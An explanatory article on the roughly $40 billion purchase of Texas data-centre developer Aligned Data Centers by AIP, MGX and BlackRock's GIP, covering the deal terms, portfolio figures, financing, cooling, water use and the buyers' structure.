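# The $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers

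## What was bought, by whom and when?

Aligned Data Centers is a Texas company that designs, builds and runs data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind cloud services and artificial intelligence. On 21 July 2026 a group of three investors (the consortium) took ownership of the whole company. They were the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), an investment vehicle that aims to put $30 billion of equity into AI infrastructure; MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investment company; and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), the infrastructure investment business of the US asset manager BlackRock. GIP and MGX are also among AIP's founders. The sellers were two infrastructure funds under Macquarie Asset Management (Macquarie), part of an Australian financial group, and investors who had put in money alongside them.

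Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced that the consortium had acquired 100% of Aligned's equity at an enterprise value of about $40 billion, a figure that covers the entire business, including the part financed by lenders. In connection with the closing, the consortium also committed $5 billion of growth capital. This money is for expanding Aligned; it is not part of the purchase price and does not go to the former owners. Press coverage tended to combine the two sums. For example, the headline of *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* (Dina, 2026) described the deal as closing and then getting "$5bn bigger".

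Andrew Schaap remains Aligned's chief executive after the closing, and the existing management team stays with him. The company keeps its headquarters in the Dallas suburb of Plano, at 2800 Summit Avenue, according to The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026). Aligned was also promised "operational independence" in the closing announcement. An owner of all the equity can normally replace a company's board, and through it the managers, so this promise is best read as a statement of the buyers' intentions. It is not public whether any contract backs it.

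### From first report to closing

Before the parties announced the deal, Bloomberg reported on Thursday 2 October 2025, US time, that GIP was close to buying Aligned. Abraham and Rajan (2025), in *GIP nears deal to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion*, relayed the story for Reuters that evening but could not immediately verify it. Bloomberg's updated version of 3 October, *BlackRock’s GIP Nears $40 Billion Aligned Data Centers Deal* (2025), cited unnamed people who described advanced talks, a value of about $40 billion and an agreement that might come within days. Sriram (2025), in *GIP in talks to buy Aligned Data Centers, sources say*, reported the same day that two people had confirmed the talks and that one of them had given the same value.

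The parties signed and announced the agreement on 15 October 2025, at the leaked value but a little later than "within days". Signing a sale of this kind binds both sides, but the sellers keep the company until a set of conditions are met. At signing, the consortium named these as regulatory approvals and "customary closing conditions", according to Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025). The consortium expected to close in the first half of 2026.

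That period ended on 30 June, and the sale closed on 21 July, three weeks late and a little over nine months after signing. Neither the buyers nor the seller, Macquarie Asset Management (2026), gave a reason for the delay in their closing announcements, but three weeks is short for a sale that needed regulators' consent. There is also no public sign of a renegotiation. The parties gave the enterprise value as "approximately $40 billion" at both signing and closing, although a figure that round would hide a modest change. The only new sum at closing was the $5 billion. In October the consortium had mentioned capital to speed up Aligned's growth without giving an amount.

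### Buildings, chips and megawatts

A data centre houses computers in rows of racks. Grid connections, transformers, batteries and backup generators supply their power, cooling systems keep them from overheating, and fibre-optic lines connect them to the outside world. Several data centres often share one site, which the industry calls a campus.

The company that owns a data centre often does not own the computers inside it. For example, Aligned announced in *Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure* (2025) that Lambda, a cloud business, would occupy DFW-04, an Aligned data centre in Plano. Aligned supplies the building, the power and a liquid cooling system. Lambda installs its cloud platform, which runs on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Lambda's customers use those chips for their own work. Nelson, in *Aligned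 Partners With Lambda on $700M Data Center Project in Plano*, described a building of 425,000 square feet on 44 acres, due to be available in 2026.

Lambda is a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Aligned's larger customers are hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that run computing at very large scale. Hyperscalers own many data centres themselves, but they can also sell a building and keep using it. In November 2026 a Blackstone data centre trust called BXDC bought 75% of 13 Amazon Web Services buildings in a $5 billion sale and leaseback (Dina, 2026, *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*). In a sale and leaseback the seller becomes the tenant, so Amazon's cloud business goes on using the buildings.

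Aligned is a very large data centre developer, a kind of firm the public rarely notices. Roberts (2026), in *Can a developer turn data centers’ reputation around?*, observed that people who want better data centres tend to think of Amazon or Meta, although a developer they have not heard of often acquires the site, arranges its electricity supply and negotiates with local officials.

The consortium bought a company whose business is buildings, land, electrical equipment and access to power. Where a tenant has already taken a building, the computing inside is the tenant's to use or sell, and a change of landlord does not by itself transfer any of it to the new owners. Reuters' *BlackRock, Nvidia-backed group strikes $40 billion AI data center deal* (2025) presented the purchase as a way "to secure coveted computing capacity" for AI, which is too strong if taken literally. The new owners may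 gain more influence over what Aligned builds next, and for whom.

Aligned and its owners state the company's size in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), units of electrical power, instead of the floor space an ordinary landlord would give. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a better guide to computing capacity because a data centre that can feed 100 MW to its computers can run about twice as many chips of a given type as one that can feed them 50 MW. Two halls of equal area can hold very different amounts of computing, depending on how tightly the operator packs the racks and how much heat the cooling can remove. Power is also hard to get, and Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) lists access to it, along with customer commitments and new kinds of financing, among the factors now changing the economics of AI data centres.

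Deals are therefore reported with a power figure. When Digital Realty, another data centre company, bought Blackstone's majority stake in three Virginia data centres in June 2026, Mergers & Acquisitions' *Digital Realty Acquires Blackstone's Majority Stake in Three Virginia Data Centers* (2026) gave their size as 288 MW of "IT capacity", which is the power available to the computers, excluding what the cooling and the rest of the building use. Aligned's headline totals have no such label, so it is unclear whether they count power at the computers or at the site's grid connection, and they may not be directly comparable with other companies' figures.

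### Funds, enterprise value and equity

Macquarie and GIP both manage infrastructure funds. An infrastructure fund raises money from long-term investors, such as pension funds and insurers, and buys businesses that provide basic physical services, including airports, pipelines, power networks and, more recently, data centres. The manager oversees the business, often pays for its expansion, and usually sells it after some years to return the investors' money with a profit. "We don't own businesses in perpetuity," Macquarie's head, Ben Way, told Reuters after the signing, according to Verdict.

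Aligned went through that cycle under Macquarie. The first of the two selling funds, Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV, invested in April 2018, and its successor, Macquarie Infrastructure Partners V, took an additional stake in July 2020, according to Macquarie Asset Management (2025). The 2018 investment gave the first fund control. Over the following eight years, Macquarie arranged more than $5 billion of new equity for Aligned from its own funds and co-investors, according to Macquarie Asset Management's *Accelerating the growth of a market-leading data centre platform*. Before the funds sold Aligned, the company also borrowed heavily and, in 2023, bought ODATA, a Latin American data centre company.

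Because businesses like this carry a lot of debt, the price of one can mean two quite different sums. The usual relation is, roughly:

enterprise value = equity + debt − cash

For example, a company that owns a single data centre might owe its lenders $60 million and have $10 million in the bank. If a buyer agrees to pay $50 million for all its shares, the enterprise value is 50 + 60 − 10, or $100 million. Newspapers would call this a $100 million deal, but the former owners would receive $50 million. The debt stays in the company or the buyer replaces it with new loans, and either way the lenders have to be paid before the new owners see a profit.

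Suppose the buyer then puts another $20 million of equity into the company for a second building. Cash rises to $30 million and equity to $70 million, so the enterprise value is still $100 million (70 + 60 − 30). Enterprise value grows only later, as the company turns the cash into a building that is worth something. The $20 million represents growth capital in this example, and none of it goes to the former owners.

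Aligned's $40 billion corresponds to the $100 million. The parties have not published the figure that corresponds to the $50 million, though Infrastructure Investor's *Macquarie exits Aligned Data Centers in $40bn sale to GIP consortium* (2025) put the buyers' equity cheque at $21 billion. The parties also have not disclosed whether the $5 billion will all be equity, or when Aligned will receive it.

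### The portfolio at signing and at closing

Aligned's stated portfolio grew between the two dates, much more in megawatts than in sites.

| | Signing, 15 October 2025 | Closing, 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campuses | 50 | 51 |
| Operational and planned capacity | more than 5 GW | more than 6.4 GW |
| Data centres, finished and unfinished | 78 | 87 |

Both capacity figures include sites still under construction or only planned, as well as data centres already running. The consortium said so at signing, with the words "including assets under development", but it did not disclose then or at closing how much capacity was running.

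The increase is about 1.4 GW, or 28%, with one additional campus. Average capacity per campus rose from roughly 100 MW to roughly 125 MW. Aligned may have enlarged its plans for sites it already had, or the new campus may be very large. One project can change the total substantially. For example, the company has broken ground on a 2 GW campus at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which would make up nearly a third of the 6.4 GW if the total includes all of it. Without a list of sites, we can't tell where the extra capacity came from. The stated enterprise value did not change. This could be because buyers and sellers generally settle a price, or a formula for one, at signing, and because planned capacity costs far less than capacity in a finished building.

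The count of data centres is the least reliable row in the table. The October figure, from The Real Deal, covers buildings in operation or under construction. The July figure, from Aligned Data Centers' home page, *Powering What’s Next, Protecting What Matters*, covers those "under management & future development", which may include buildings nobody has started. Some of the apparent rise from 78 to 87 could come from the change in definition.

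Inconsistent wording elsewhere adds to the confusion. At signing, the buyers cited 50 campuses, Macquarie "50 data centers", and Reuters nearly 80 facilities. Macquarie's later account of its investment gives both 51 campuses and 51 data centres, and in one place describes the whole 6.4 GW as "planned future capacity". Aligned Data Centers' *Hyperscale Campuses & Build-to-Scale* page lists the 6.4 GW as "committed power capacity", but further down gives a figure of over 5 GW under the same label. The campus count and the phrase "operational and planned" are the safest to rely on, since buyers and seller both used them at closing.

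Macquarie measures Aligned's growth by comparing operating capacity with a total that includes planned capacity. The rise is from 85 MW at two working data centres to more than 6.4 GW across 51 campuses, or about 75 times as much. Operating capacity must have grown by a smaller factor, which outsiders can't calculate from the published totals.

Some evidence suggests that the unbuilt share is large. Aligned raised $12 billion in January 2025 to expand, and nine months later Bloomberg's *BlackRock Pursues a Lesser-Known Firm in Biggest Data-Center Buy* (2025) reported that much of that construction was "still in the works". After the deal closed, BTW Media noted that Aligned had disclosed no increase in operating capacity, and that each planned campus still needed funding, power, approvals and construction before a customer could use it.

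## What does Aligned build, and how does it make money?

Aligned finds sites with access to power, builds data centres on them and leases the space to companies that bring their own computers. It borrows against the rent to help pay for the next site. Aligned is private and does not publish its revenue, profit or occupancy. Its financing announcements and outside reviews of its debt give some details, and similar deals by other companies suggest the usual terms.

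### From two data centres to two continents

Aligned was founded in 2013, according to Sustainalytics' *Aligned Green Finance Framework Second Party Opinion* (2021). When Macquarie's first fund invested in 2018, Aligned had two data centres, in Dallas and Phoenix, with a combined capacity of 85 MW. Mission Critical reported that it was finishing a third that year in West Jordan, near Salt Lake City, a 300,000-square-foot building for cloud providers and other businesses.

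Aligned later expanded to Northern Virginia and Chicago. In May 2021 it broke ground on a campus in the Chicago suburb of Northlake, with 48 MW in the first building and more than 100 MW planned in total, according to CommercialSearch's *$1.4B Data Center Issue Sets Record* (2021). The planned campus alone would have more capacity than all the sites Aligned had been running three years earlier. At the time, the company still had only about 100 employees.

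Aligned entered Latin America by buying ODATA, a deal it announced in December 2022 and completed in May 2023. ODATA's markets are São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Bogotá, Querétaro and Santiago, according to TeleSíntese's *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026). The consortium acquired ODATA along with the rest of Aligned. ODATA also produces power, and Macquarie Asset Management described it as the first hyperscale data centre company in Brazil to become an independent producer of renewable energy.

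Other investors joined Macquarie. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, took a minority stake in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. Abu Dhabi money was therefore in Aligned well before MGX made its bid. Blackstone put in $600 million, according to Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned News*.

The largest financing before the sale came in January 2025, when Aligned Data Centers (2025) announced more than $5 billion of new primary equity and more than $7 billion of debt commitments. Primary equity means newly issued shares, so this was growth capital. A debt commitment is a lender's promise to provide a loan on agreed conditions, so the widely quoted total of $12 billion included promised loans as well as equity. Macquarie says it arranged "more than $5 billion" of new equity over its eight years with Aligned, so this round probably supplied most of it.

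Aligned said the money would speed up "5+GW of planned future capacity". Nine months later, the buyers gave the total of operational and planned capacity as "more than 5 GW". These figures are consistent with only a small share being operational, but they are not strong evidence of it because the labels are loose. Aligned's *Gigascale AI Campuses* page describes 5 GW or more as "contracted and available capacity", and a customer can contract for a building that does not exist yet.

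Aligned has not published how much of its capacity is operating, under construction or only planned. In January 2025, Data Center Dynamics listed operating US campuses in Chicago, Dallas, Phoenix, Salt Lake City and Northern Virginia, and more sites in development in Maryland, Ohio, Illinois and Virginia.

### What tenants pay for

Aligned sells capacity in two main ways. In colocation, customers rent space and power in a data centre that Aligned owns and runs, often alongside other tenants. Aligned also builds data centres to order for large customers, under the name "Build-to-Scale". A hyperscaler that takes a whole building can influence its layout, power supply and cooling before construction starts. Colocation customers have to choose from existing space, but they can usually take less of it and for a shorter time.

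Rents in both cases depend mainly on power. CREFC, a trade association for US commercial property lenders, gives these typical terms:

| Type of facility | Typical size | Length of lease | Monthly rent per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale, with one large technology company as tenant | 40 to more than 100 MW | 10–15 years | $100–150 |
| Wholesale colocation, with several businesses | 5–40 MW | 5–10 years | $150–250 |
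| Retail colocation, with many small tenants | 1–10 MW | 1–3 years | $200–400 |

Judging by its customers, most of Aligned's business belongs in the first two rows. A 100 MW building at hyperscale rates would bring in $120 million to $180 million a year. Tenants pay for capacity, so they generally owe rent even when some of their computers are idle.

Actual leases vary more than the table suggests. Quartz (2026) reported that Applied Digital, another US developer, signed a 15-year lease worth $7.5 billion for 300 MW. The rent averages about $139 per kilowatt per month. An 80 MW data centre in northern Virginia earns $65.1 million a year in base rent, according to the credit-rating agency KBRA (2026). That is about $68 per kilowatt per month, half as much, possibly because the lease is older. Even if Aligned's operating capacity were known, an estimate of its rent from market averages could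 easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The tenant also pays for electricity. The landlord usually meters the power used by the computers and cooling and passes on the cost. CREFC estimates that these charges make up 15–20% of a hyperscale facility's revenue, compared with 70–80% from base rent. A rise in power prices can therefore increase a data centre company's revenue without making it more profitable. Many hyperscale leases, including the one for the Virginia building, are also "triple-net", meaning that the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Aligned has not published its lease terms, so how much cost risk it keeps is unknown.

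Tenants normally buy the chips too, so the landlord doesn't own the most expensive and fastest-ageing equipment. However, the landlord still loses rent if a tenant's business fails and the tenant stops paying.

Lambda is one of the few tenants Aligned has named. Its $700 million building in Plano will have its own substation, according to Nelson, but neither company has disclosed the length of the lease, the rent or how much power Lambda has reserved. Aligned mostly describes its other customers by category: hyperscalers, neoclouds, large businesses and federal agencies.

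Such secrecy is common. Applied Digital did not name its hyperscaler, and Hut 8 declined to identify the tenant behind a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Both developers are publicly traded and told investors what the contracts were worth. Aligned has no public shareholders, so even the size of its contracts usually stays private.

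### One project, from land to refinancing

A project starts with land and power. Aligned advertises a "power-first philosophy", which makes sense because a cheap site is of little use if the local utility can't supply it for years. The developer applies for a grid connection, studies what new lines or substations the site needs, and may pay for some of them. Aligned has also tried to get more out of existing grids. According to ServerNews' *Aligned Data Centers представила высокоэффективную систему воздушного охлаждения Delta Cube 3.0* (2026), it plans a 62-megawatt-hour on-site battery with the energy company Calibrant. A battery can supply part of a data centre's power during the few hours when the grid is most strained, which may let the utility connect the site sooner.

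Next, the developer looks for a tenant. It can start building without one, but a signed lease makes borrowing much easier. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) advises developers who plan to sell bonds later to draft the lease "backward from the target rating", so that it supports both the construction loan and the bonds that replace it. In the safest arrangement the firm describes, a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating (a low estimated risk of default) leases the campus from a fixed date for at least as long as the bonds last, and the tenant or its parent guarantees the rent. The bonds then carry a rating close to the tenant's. A neocloud with weaker credit can't provide the same support unless a stronger company backs it.

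A developer with a strong enough lease can borrow billions of dollars before the building exists. Related Digital and Blackstone, for example, financed construction of a 974 MW campus in Michigan with $14 billion of notes. KBRA (2026) rated the notes BBB, which is investment grade. Oracle had already leased the entire campus, and its parent company guaranteed the leases.

Aligned has tended to borrow against groups of sites. In 2020 it arranged a $1 billion credit facility, with $750 million in term loans and a $250 million revolving line, according to Connect CRE's *Aligned Completes $1B Debt Raise, Among Largest in Data Centers*. A revolving line lets the company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. The facility was "sustainability-linked", meaning that some of the terms depend on environmental targets, such as matching the company's electricity use with renewable energy. Macquarie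 puts Aligned's total sustainability-linked loans at more than $8 billion.

In March, four months before the sale closed, Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced a newer credit line, a $2.58 billion revolving facility for projects nearing completion. The lenders include insurers and pension funds. The facility is secured by an initial group of six projects, which are in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia according to CommercialSearch's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*. It lasts three years, with two possible one-year extensions, and Aligned intends to enlarge it as it adds projects. The company presented it as a way to preserve equity. When lenders fund a late-stage project, the owners can put their own money into land or early construction elsewhere.

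After construction and testing, the tenant installs its equipment and starts paying rent. The building is now much less risky, so Aligned can replace the construction debt with cheaper or longer-lasting loans. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build, with $700 million from lenders and $300 million from the owners. Once full, it earns $100 million a year after operating costs. New lenders might then advance $800 million at 6%. Aligned would use $700 million to repay the construction loan and have $100 million left for its next project. It would still own the building and keep $52 million a year after interest. But because the debt has grown, a vacancy would do more financial damage.

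### Borrowing against pooled rents

Since 2021 Aligned has done part of this refinancing through securitisation, which means selling investors notes that are repaid from a pool of assets. Aligned places several finished data centres in a subsidiary, which issues the notes. Tenants' rents cover the buildings' running costs first, then the interest and repayments due to noteholders, and Aligned receives the rest. The notes come in classes, and when money is short the senior class is paid before the junior one. If rents fall far enough, noteholders can seek repayment from the value of the data centres themselves.

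Rating agencies therefore examine both the leases and the property. S&P Global (2024) estimates what the buildings would sell for in a forced sale, lowers that estimate for safety, and tests whether the notes could still be repaid with lower occupancy and late payments. Aligned's first issue raised $1.35 billion in August 2021, of which S&P rated $1.2 billion at A- and the remaining $150 million at BBB. Three more issues in 2022 and 2023 raised $1.24 billion.

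One week after the consortium took over, Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced another $1.183 billion in notes, up from an initial target of $905 million because of investor demand. The announcement contains some of the best public evidence about Aligned's tenants. The four campuses that back the notes have 14 customers, and large companies with investment-grade ratings pay more than 90% of the adjusted annual base rent.

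This is reassuring about the four campuses, but they are a small part of a portfolio of 51, and a company setting up a securitisation picks buildings that will appeal to lenders. The announcement doesn't show how evenly the 14 customers share the rent, so one of them could pay most of it. It also omits the power capacity, occupancy and lease lengths that buyers of the notes would expect to see. KBRA has published such details for a rival, QTS, whose pool of 12 data centres has 493.5 MW, all leased to investment-grade hyperscalers on initial terms of 15 to 20 years.

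Aligned expects to repay the new notes after five years. Few landlords could do that from rent alone, so it will probably have to borrow again at whatever interest rates apply then. Aligned will use the money from the notes for new development, maturing debts and the reserve accounts that the notes require.

### Why AI racks need liquid

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A rack that draws 100 kW gives off as much heat as 50 two-kilowatt room heaters, in about the space of a large wardrobe. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, says AI data centres routinely exceed 50 to 120 kW per rack and may go higher.

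Air cools poorly at these densities because it holds so little heat. If the air passing through a 120 kW rack warms by 25°C, the rack needs about four cubic metres of air per second. Little more than one litre of water per second could carry off the same heat with the same rise in temperature. Beyond some density, the fans and gaps needed for air become impractical, and bringing liquid close to the chips is easier.

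Aligned's air-cooling system, Delta³ or "Delta Cube", cools the hot air that servers blow into an enclosed aisle between the racks. The air rises into a space above the ceiling and flows to equipment galleries outside the computer hall, where fans draw it across coils of narrow channels containing chilled water. The water absorbs the heat, and the air returns to the servers at about 25°C. Pipes carry the warmed water to chillers, large refrigeration machines that transfer the heat to the air outdoors, and the cooled water returns to the coils. The brochure for *Aligned Advanced Cooling Lab* (2025) gives the temperature and layout.

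Aligned says that Delta³ can cool racks of up to 50 kW and that its fans use 1% as much power as the computers, compared with 10% for a typical conventional unit. In November 2026, Aligned announced a new version, developed with the cooling manufacturer Munters, that provides 10% more cooling in the same floor space. Its limit is still 50 kW per rack, which is at the bottom of ASHRAE's range for AI.

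Aligned introduced DeltaFlow in 2024 to cool denser racks. It has two separate loops of liquid, with a heat exchanger that passes heat between them. One loop holds the building's chilled water. In the other, pumps send a mixture of water and propylene glycol, an antifreeze, to the racks. In the most direct arrangement, the mixture runs through metal plates attached to the chips. It absorbs the chips' heat through the plates and passes it through the heat exchanger to the building's water, which carries it to the same chillers that serve Delta³. Keeping the loops separate protects the fine channels near the chips from dirt in the building's water.

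Aligned says its DeltaFlow liquid cooling system can handle 350 kW per rack, or more than 600 kW with air cooling added (*Next-Generation Cooling for the Most Demanding Workloads*). Most liquid-cooled racks need some air cooling because memory, power supplies and other parts also get warm. At NLR, a US national laboratory, liquid has to capture at least 90% of the heat from the main computing centre, and air removes the rest.

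A DeltaFlow unit takes up the same space as a Delta³ unit and uses the same chilled water, so Aligned can swap one for the other without rebuilding the hall. This could be worth a lot to a landlord, because a 15-year lease may outlast several generations of chips, and a building that can cool only the first would be hard to lease again. The cooling capacities are Aligned's own figures, and it has not published independent tests of them.

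### Does Aligned use little water?

Water use depends mostly on how heat leaves the site. Many older data centres use evaporative cooling, in which some of the water turns to vapour and carries heat away, so they have to keep adding more. A closed loop circulates the same water, and very little is lost if the chillers release their heat into dry air. Novva, another data centre company in West Jordan, used 55,000 gallons to fill its closed loop once. Its chief executive told Grist and The Salt Lake Tribune that evaporative cooling would have taken about 250 million gallons a year.

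Aligned says its cooling works in this second way. *Protecting Regional Water Resources* (2025), a company case study, claims "near-zero outside water usage" and savings of tens of millions of gallons per data centre each year compared with older designs. It also claims that Aligned's data centres can operate "without any reliance on local water supplies".

Public records from Utah show that this isn't true of the whole company. Between October 2024 and September 2025, Aligned used 80 million gallons of water in West Valley and 47.4 million in West Jordan, according to figures the Tribune obtained from local water providers. Together, that is about the same as the 126 million gallons used by the National Security Agency's large data centre nearby. Novva's campus used 3 million gallons, two-thirds of it on landscaping.

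Documents on Aligned's own debt also indicate that its cooling consumes water in several of its main US markets. Sustainalytics reviewed the projects that the securitised notes refinanced, using information from Aligned. Its *Annual Review* (2023) describes the data centres behind the 2021 notes, in Phoenix, Ashburn, Salt Lake City and Dallas, as "water-based". A later review, *Aligned Energy Holdings, LP* (2024), applies the term to sites in Salt Lake City, Ashburn and Northlake. The label may be a mistake for Northlake, whose energy rating would meet the review's limit for water-free designs but not its stricter limit for water-based ones.

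The most likely explanation is that older buildings use evaporation and newer ones do not. West Jordan was Aligned's first Utah site, dating from 2018. According to Utah Business, in 2022 the company completed the first phase of SLC-04, a Salt Lake area data centre that it called "waterless". SLC-04 is in West Valley, where Aligned's water use was highest, so either older buildings there account for the 80 million gallons or the waterless design has not performed as advertised. The published figures cover whole cities, so they don't show which.

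Designs that save water also use more electricity. The standard measure of a data centre's efficiency is its total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Under the rules for Aligned's green notes, this ratio may be as high as 1.45 in a water-free design but only 1.35 in a water-based one. For 100 MW of computers, the two limits differ by 10 MW, though these are design limits, not measurements.

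Warmer cooling liquid could narrow the gap. Nvidia's newest systems accept liquid at 45°C, which is hot enough for simple outdoor coolers to remove the heat for much of the year with far less refrigeration, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Aligned advertises an average supply temperature of about 18°C for DeltaFlow. Summer air in Dallas or Phoenix is much hotter than that, so the chillers have to run.

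## Who are Aligned's new owners?

All three buyers raise much of their money from other investors. They are also closely connected, because GIP and MGX helped found AIP. The consortium has not published how much of Aligned each buyer owns.

### AIP

BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX launched AIP on 17 September 2024 as the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership. It planned to invest in data centres and their power supply, mainly in the United States (BlackRock, 2024). At launch, the founders aimed to raise $30 billion in equity and hoped to invest up to $100 billion including debt. At those targets, lenders would supply $70 billion, or about $2.30 for every dollar of equity.

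Other companies and state investors joined over the following nine months.

| Date | Who | Role at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | BlackRock, GIP, MGX, Microsoft | Founders |
| September 2024 | Nvidia | Supporter, offering expertise |
| March 2025 | Nvidia, xAI | New members; Nvidia also stays on as technical adviser |
| March 2025 | GE Vernova (power equipment), NextEra Energy (electricity) | Collaborators on energy supply |
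| By June 2025 | Cisco (network equipment) | Technology partner |
| June 2025 | Kuwait Investment Authority, Temasek | Financial investors |

The partnership took its present name when Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company xAI joined, a change announced in March 2025 (BlackRock, 2025). Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, chairs AIP, and MGX's chief executive is its vice chairman.

AIP held its "initial closing" in October 2025, the month it agreed to buy Aligned, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advised Temasek. An initial closing is when a fund accepts its first investors' commitments and can start investing, not when a purchase is completed. By January 2026, AIP had raised $12.5 billion, about 40% of its equity target, according to W.Media's *BlackRock and Microsoft’s tech consortium raises US$12.5 billion for AI infrastructure development* (2026).

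### MGX

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. His position is one source of the security concerns about MGX's role in the deal. The chief executive is Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi.

MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Dina, 2026), three AI developers that need a great deal of computing capacity. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* also reports that MGX had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from the region's sovereign funds, pension funds and other large institutions. MGX finished raising the money weeks before the Aligned sale closed. It therefore invests for outsiders as well as for Abu Dhabi, and it has not disclosed whose money went into Aligned.

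Aligned is one of several data centre businesses in MGX's portfolio. When the parties signed, Yahia told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the others included Vantage, a large US developer, and G42's Khazna (Essaid, *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*).

Mubadala may have been on both sides of the sale. It helped found one of the buyers, and it probably still held the minority stake in Aligned that it acquired in 2023. The public record doesn't show whether it took cash for that stake or exchanged it for a new one.

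### GIP and BlackRock

GIP manages more than $200 billion, invested in energy, transport, digital infrastructure, water and waste. In January 2024, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, agreed to buy GIP for a reported $12.5 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The purchase closed on 1 October 2024, two weeks after AIP's launch, which helps explain why the launch announcement named BlackRock and GIP as separate founders.

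GIP had already invested in data centres and electricity. In 2022 it joined the investment firm KKR in buying CyrusOne, another Dallas data centre company that serves hyperscalers, for about $15 billion including debt. GIP bought the US wind and solar business now called Clearway in 2018 and later sold half of it to the French energy company TotalEnergies.

BlackRock has kept adding to these investments. On 28 July 2026, a week after the Aligned sale closed, it formed a venture with Meta for a $14 billion data centre, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta (META), BlackRock (BLK) Form $14 Billion AI Data Center Venture*. The data centre will be in Texas. GIP is investing in it, and HPS, a private lending firm that BlackRock also owns, is helping to finance it, according to AlphaSense's *BlackRock Inc Earnings*, a summary of BlackRock's results for the third quarter of 2026.

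GIP led the group of investors in the Aligned purchase, and MGX invested alongside it, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). The leader of such a group usually does most of the negotiating and may have the most say afterwards, but it doesn't necessarily own the largest share.

### How the money may reach Aligned

Money from pension and sovereign funds could reach Aligned in at least three ways:

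- Kuwait Investment Authority, Temasek and AIP's founders → AIP → Aligned
- Abu Dhabi's state investors, other sovereign funds and pension funds → MGX → Aligned
- Pension funds, insurers and other institutions → GIP's funds and co-investment vehicles → Aligned

GIP and MGX can also invest through AIP. Suppose MGX puts $1 billion directly into the purchase and another $1 billion into AIP, which spends it on Aligned. MGX then has $2 billion in Aligned, but the half invested through AIP also shares in whatever else AIP buys and is subject to AIP's rules and fees. The list of buyers doesn't show how much MGX has invested or by which route.

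The California public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, recently committed another $2 billion to a GIP vehicle called GIP Redwood Co-Invest, according to IPE Real Assets. In a co-investment, an investor puts money into particular purchases alongside a manager's main fund, often at a lower fee. GIP's latest main fund, GIP V, had raised more than its $25 billion target by early 2026 and committed most of the money, according to Catenaa. GIP could therefore draw on large sums outside AIP, but there is no public evidence that either vehicle holds part of Aligned.

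AIP had raised $12.5 billion by January, which would not have covered the $21 billion in equity that Infrastructure Investor reported, even if AIP had spent it all on Aligned. AIP could have raised more before July, but it seems likelier that MGX, GIP's funds and co-investors paid a substantial part.

### Kuwait and Temasek

The Kuwait Investment Authority manages Kuwait's sovereign wealth. In June 2025, BlackRock (2025) called it AIP's first "financial anchor investor" from outside the founding group. An anchor investor makes a large early commitment that helps attract others. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, joined later that month without disclosing how much it invested, according to *Temasek joins Microsoft, BlackRock and MGX to develop AI infrastructure* (Ngui, 2025).

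INREV's *BlackRock consortium buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 billion deal* listed both Temasek and the Kuwait Investment Authority among the buyers, but the consortium's own announcements name only AIP, MGX and GIP. Statements by the two investors' lawyers suggest that Kuwait had the more direct part. Ropes & Gray said it had advised Temasek on its investment in AIP and did not mention Aligned, while Milbank (2026) said it had advised Wren House, the Kuwaiti authority's direct infrastructure arm, on the purchase of Aligned.

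An investor that only holds a share of a fund does not normally need its own lawyers each time the fund buys something. Kuwait may therefore have invested in Aligned through Wren House as well as through AIP, or negotiated special rights. Milbank did not disclose a stake or an amount, and the consortium did not name Wren House as a buyer.

### Did Microsoft and Nvidia buy Aligned?

Much of the press coverage gave the impression that Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI were among the buyers. When the deal was signed, Reuters reported that a consortium including those three companies and BlackRock would acquire Aligned. Tom's Hardware's *Groups including BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia, and xAI join forces* and Dallas Innovates' *North Texas’ Aligned Data Centers To Be Acquired for $40 Billion* also named the technology companies as purchasers.

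AIP was one of Aligned's three buyers, and its members include Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. These reports treat each member as if it had bought Aligned itself. A member may indirectly own a small part of Aligned if it has put money into AIP, but not if it contributes only advice. Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI have not announced direct stakes in Aligned or said how much they have invested in AIP.

The evidence that Microsoft invested is fairly good. According to the launch announcement, the company would provide "funding as well as expertise", but the announcement did not include the amount or which purchases the money would support.

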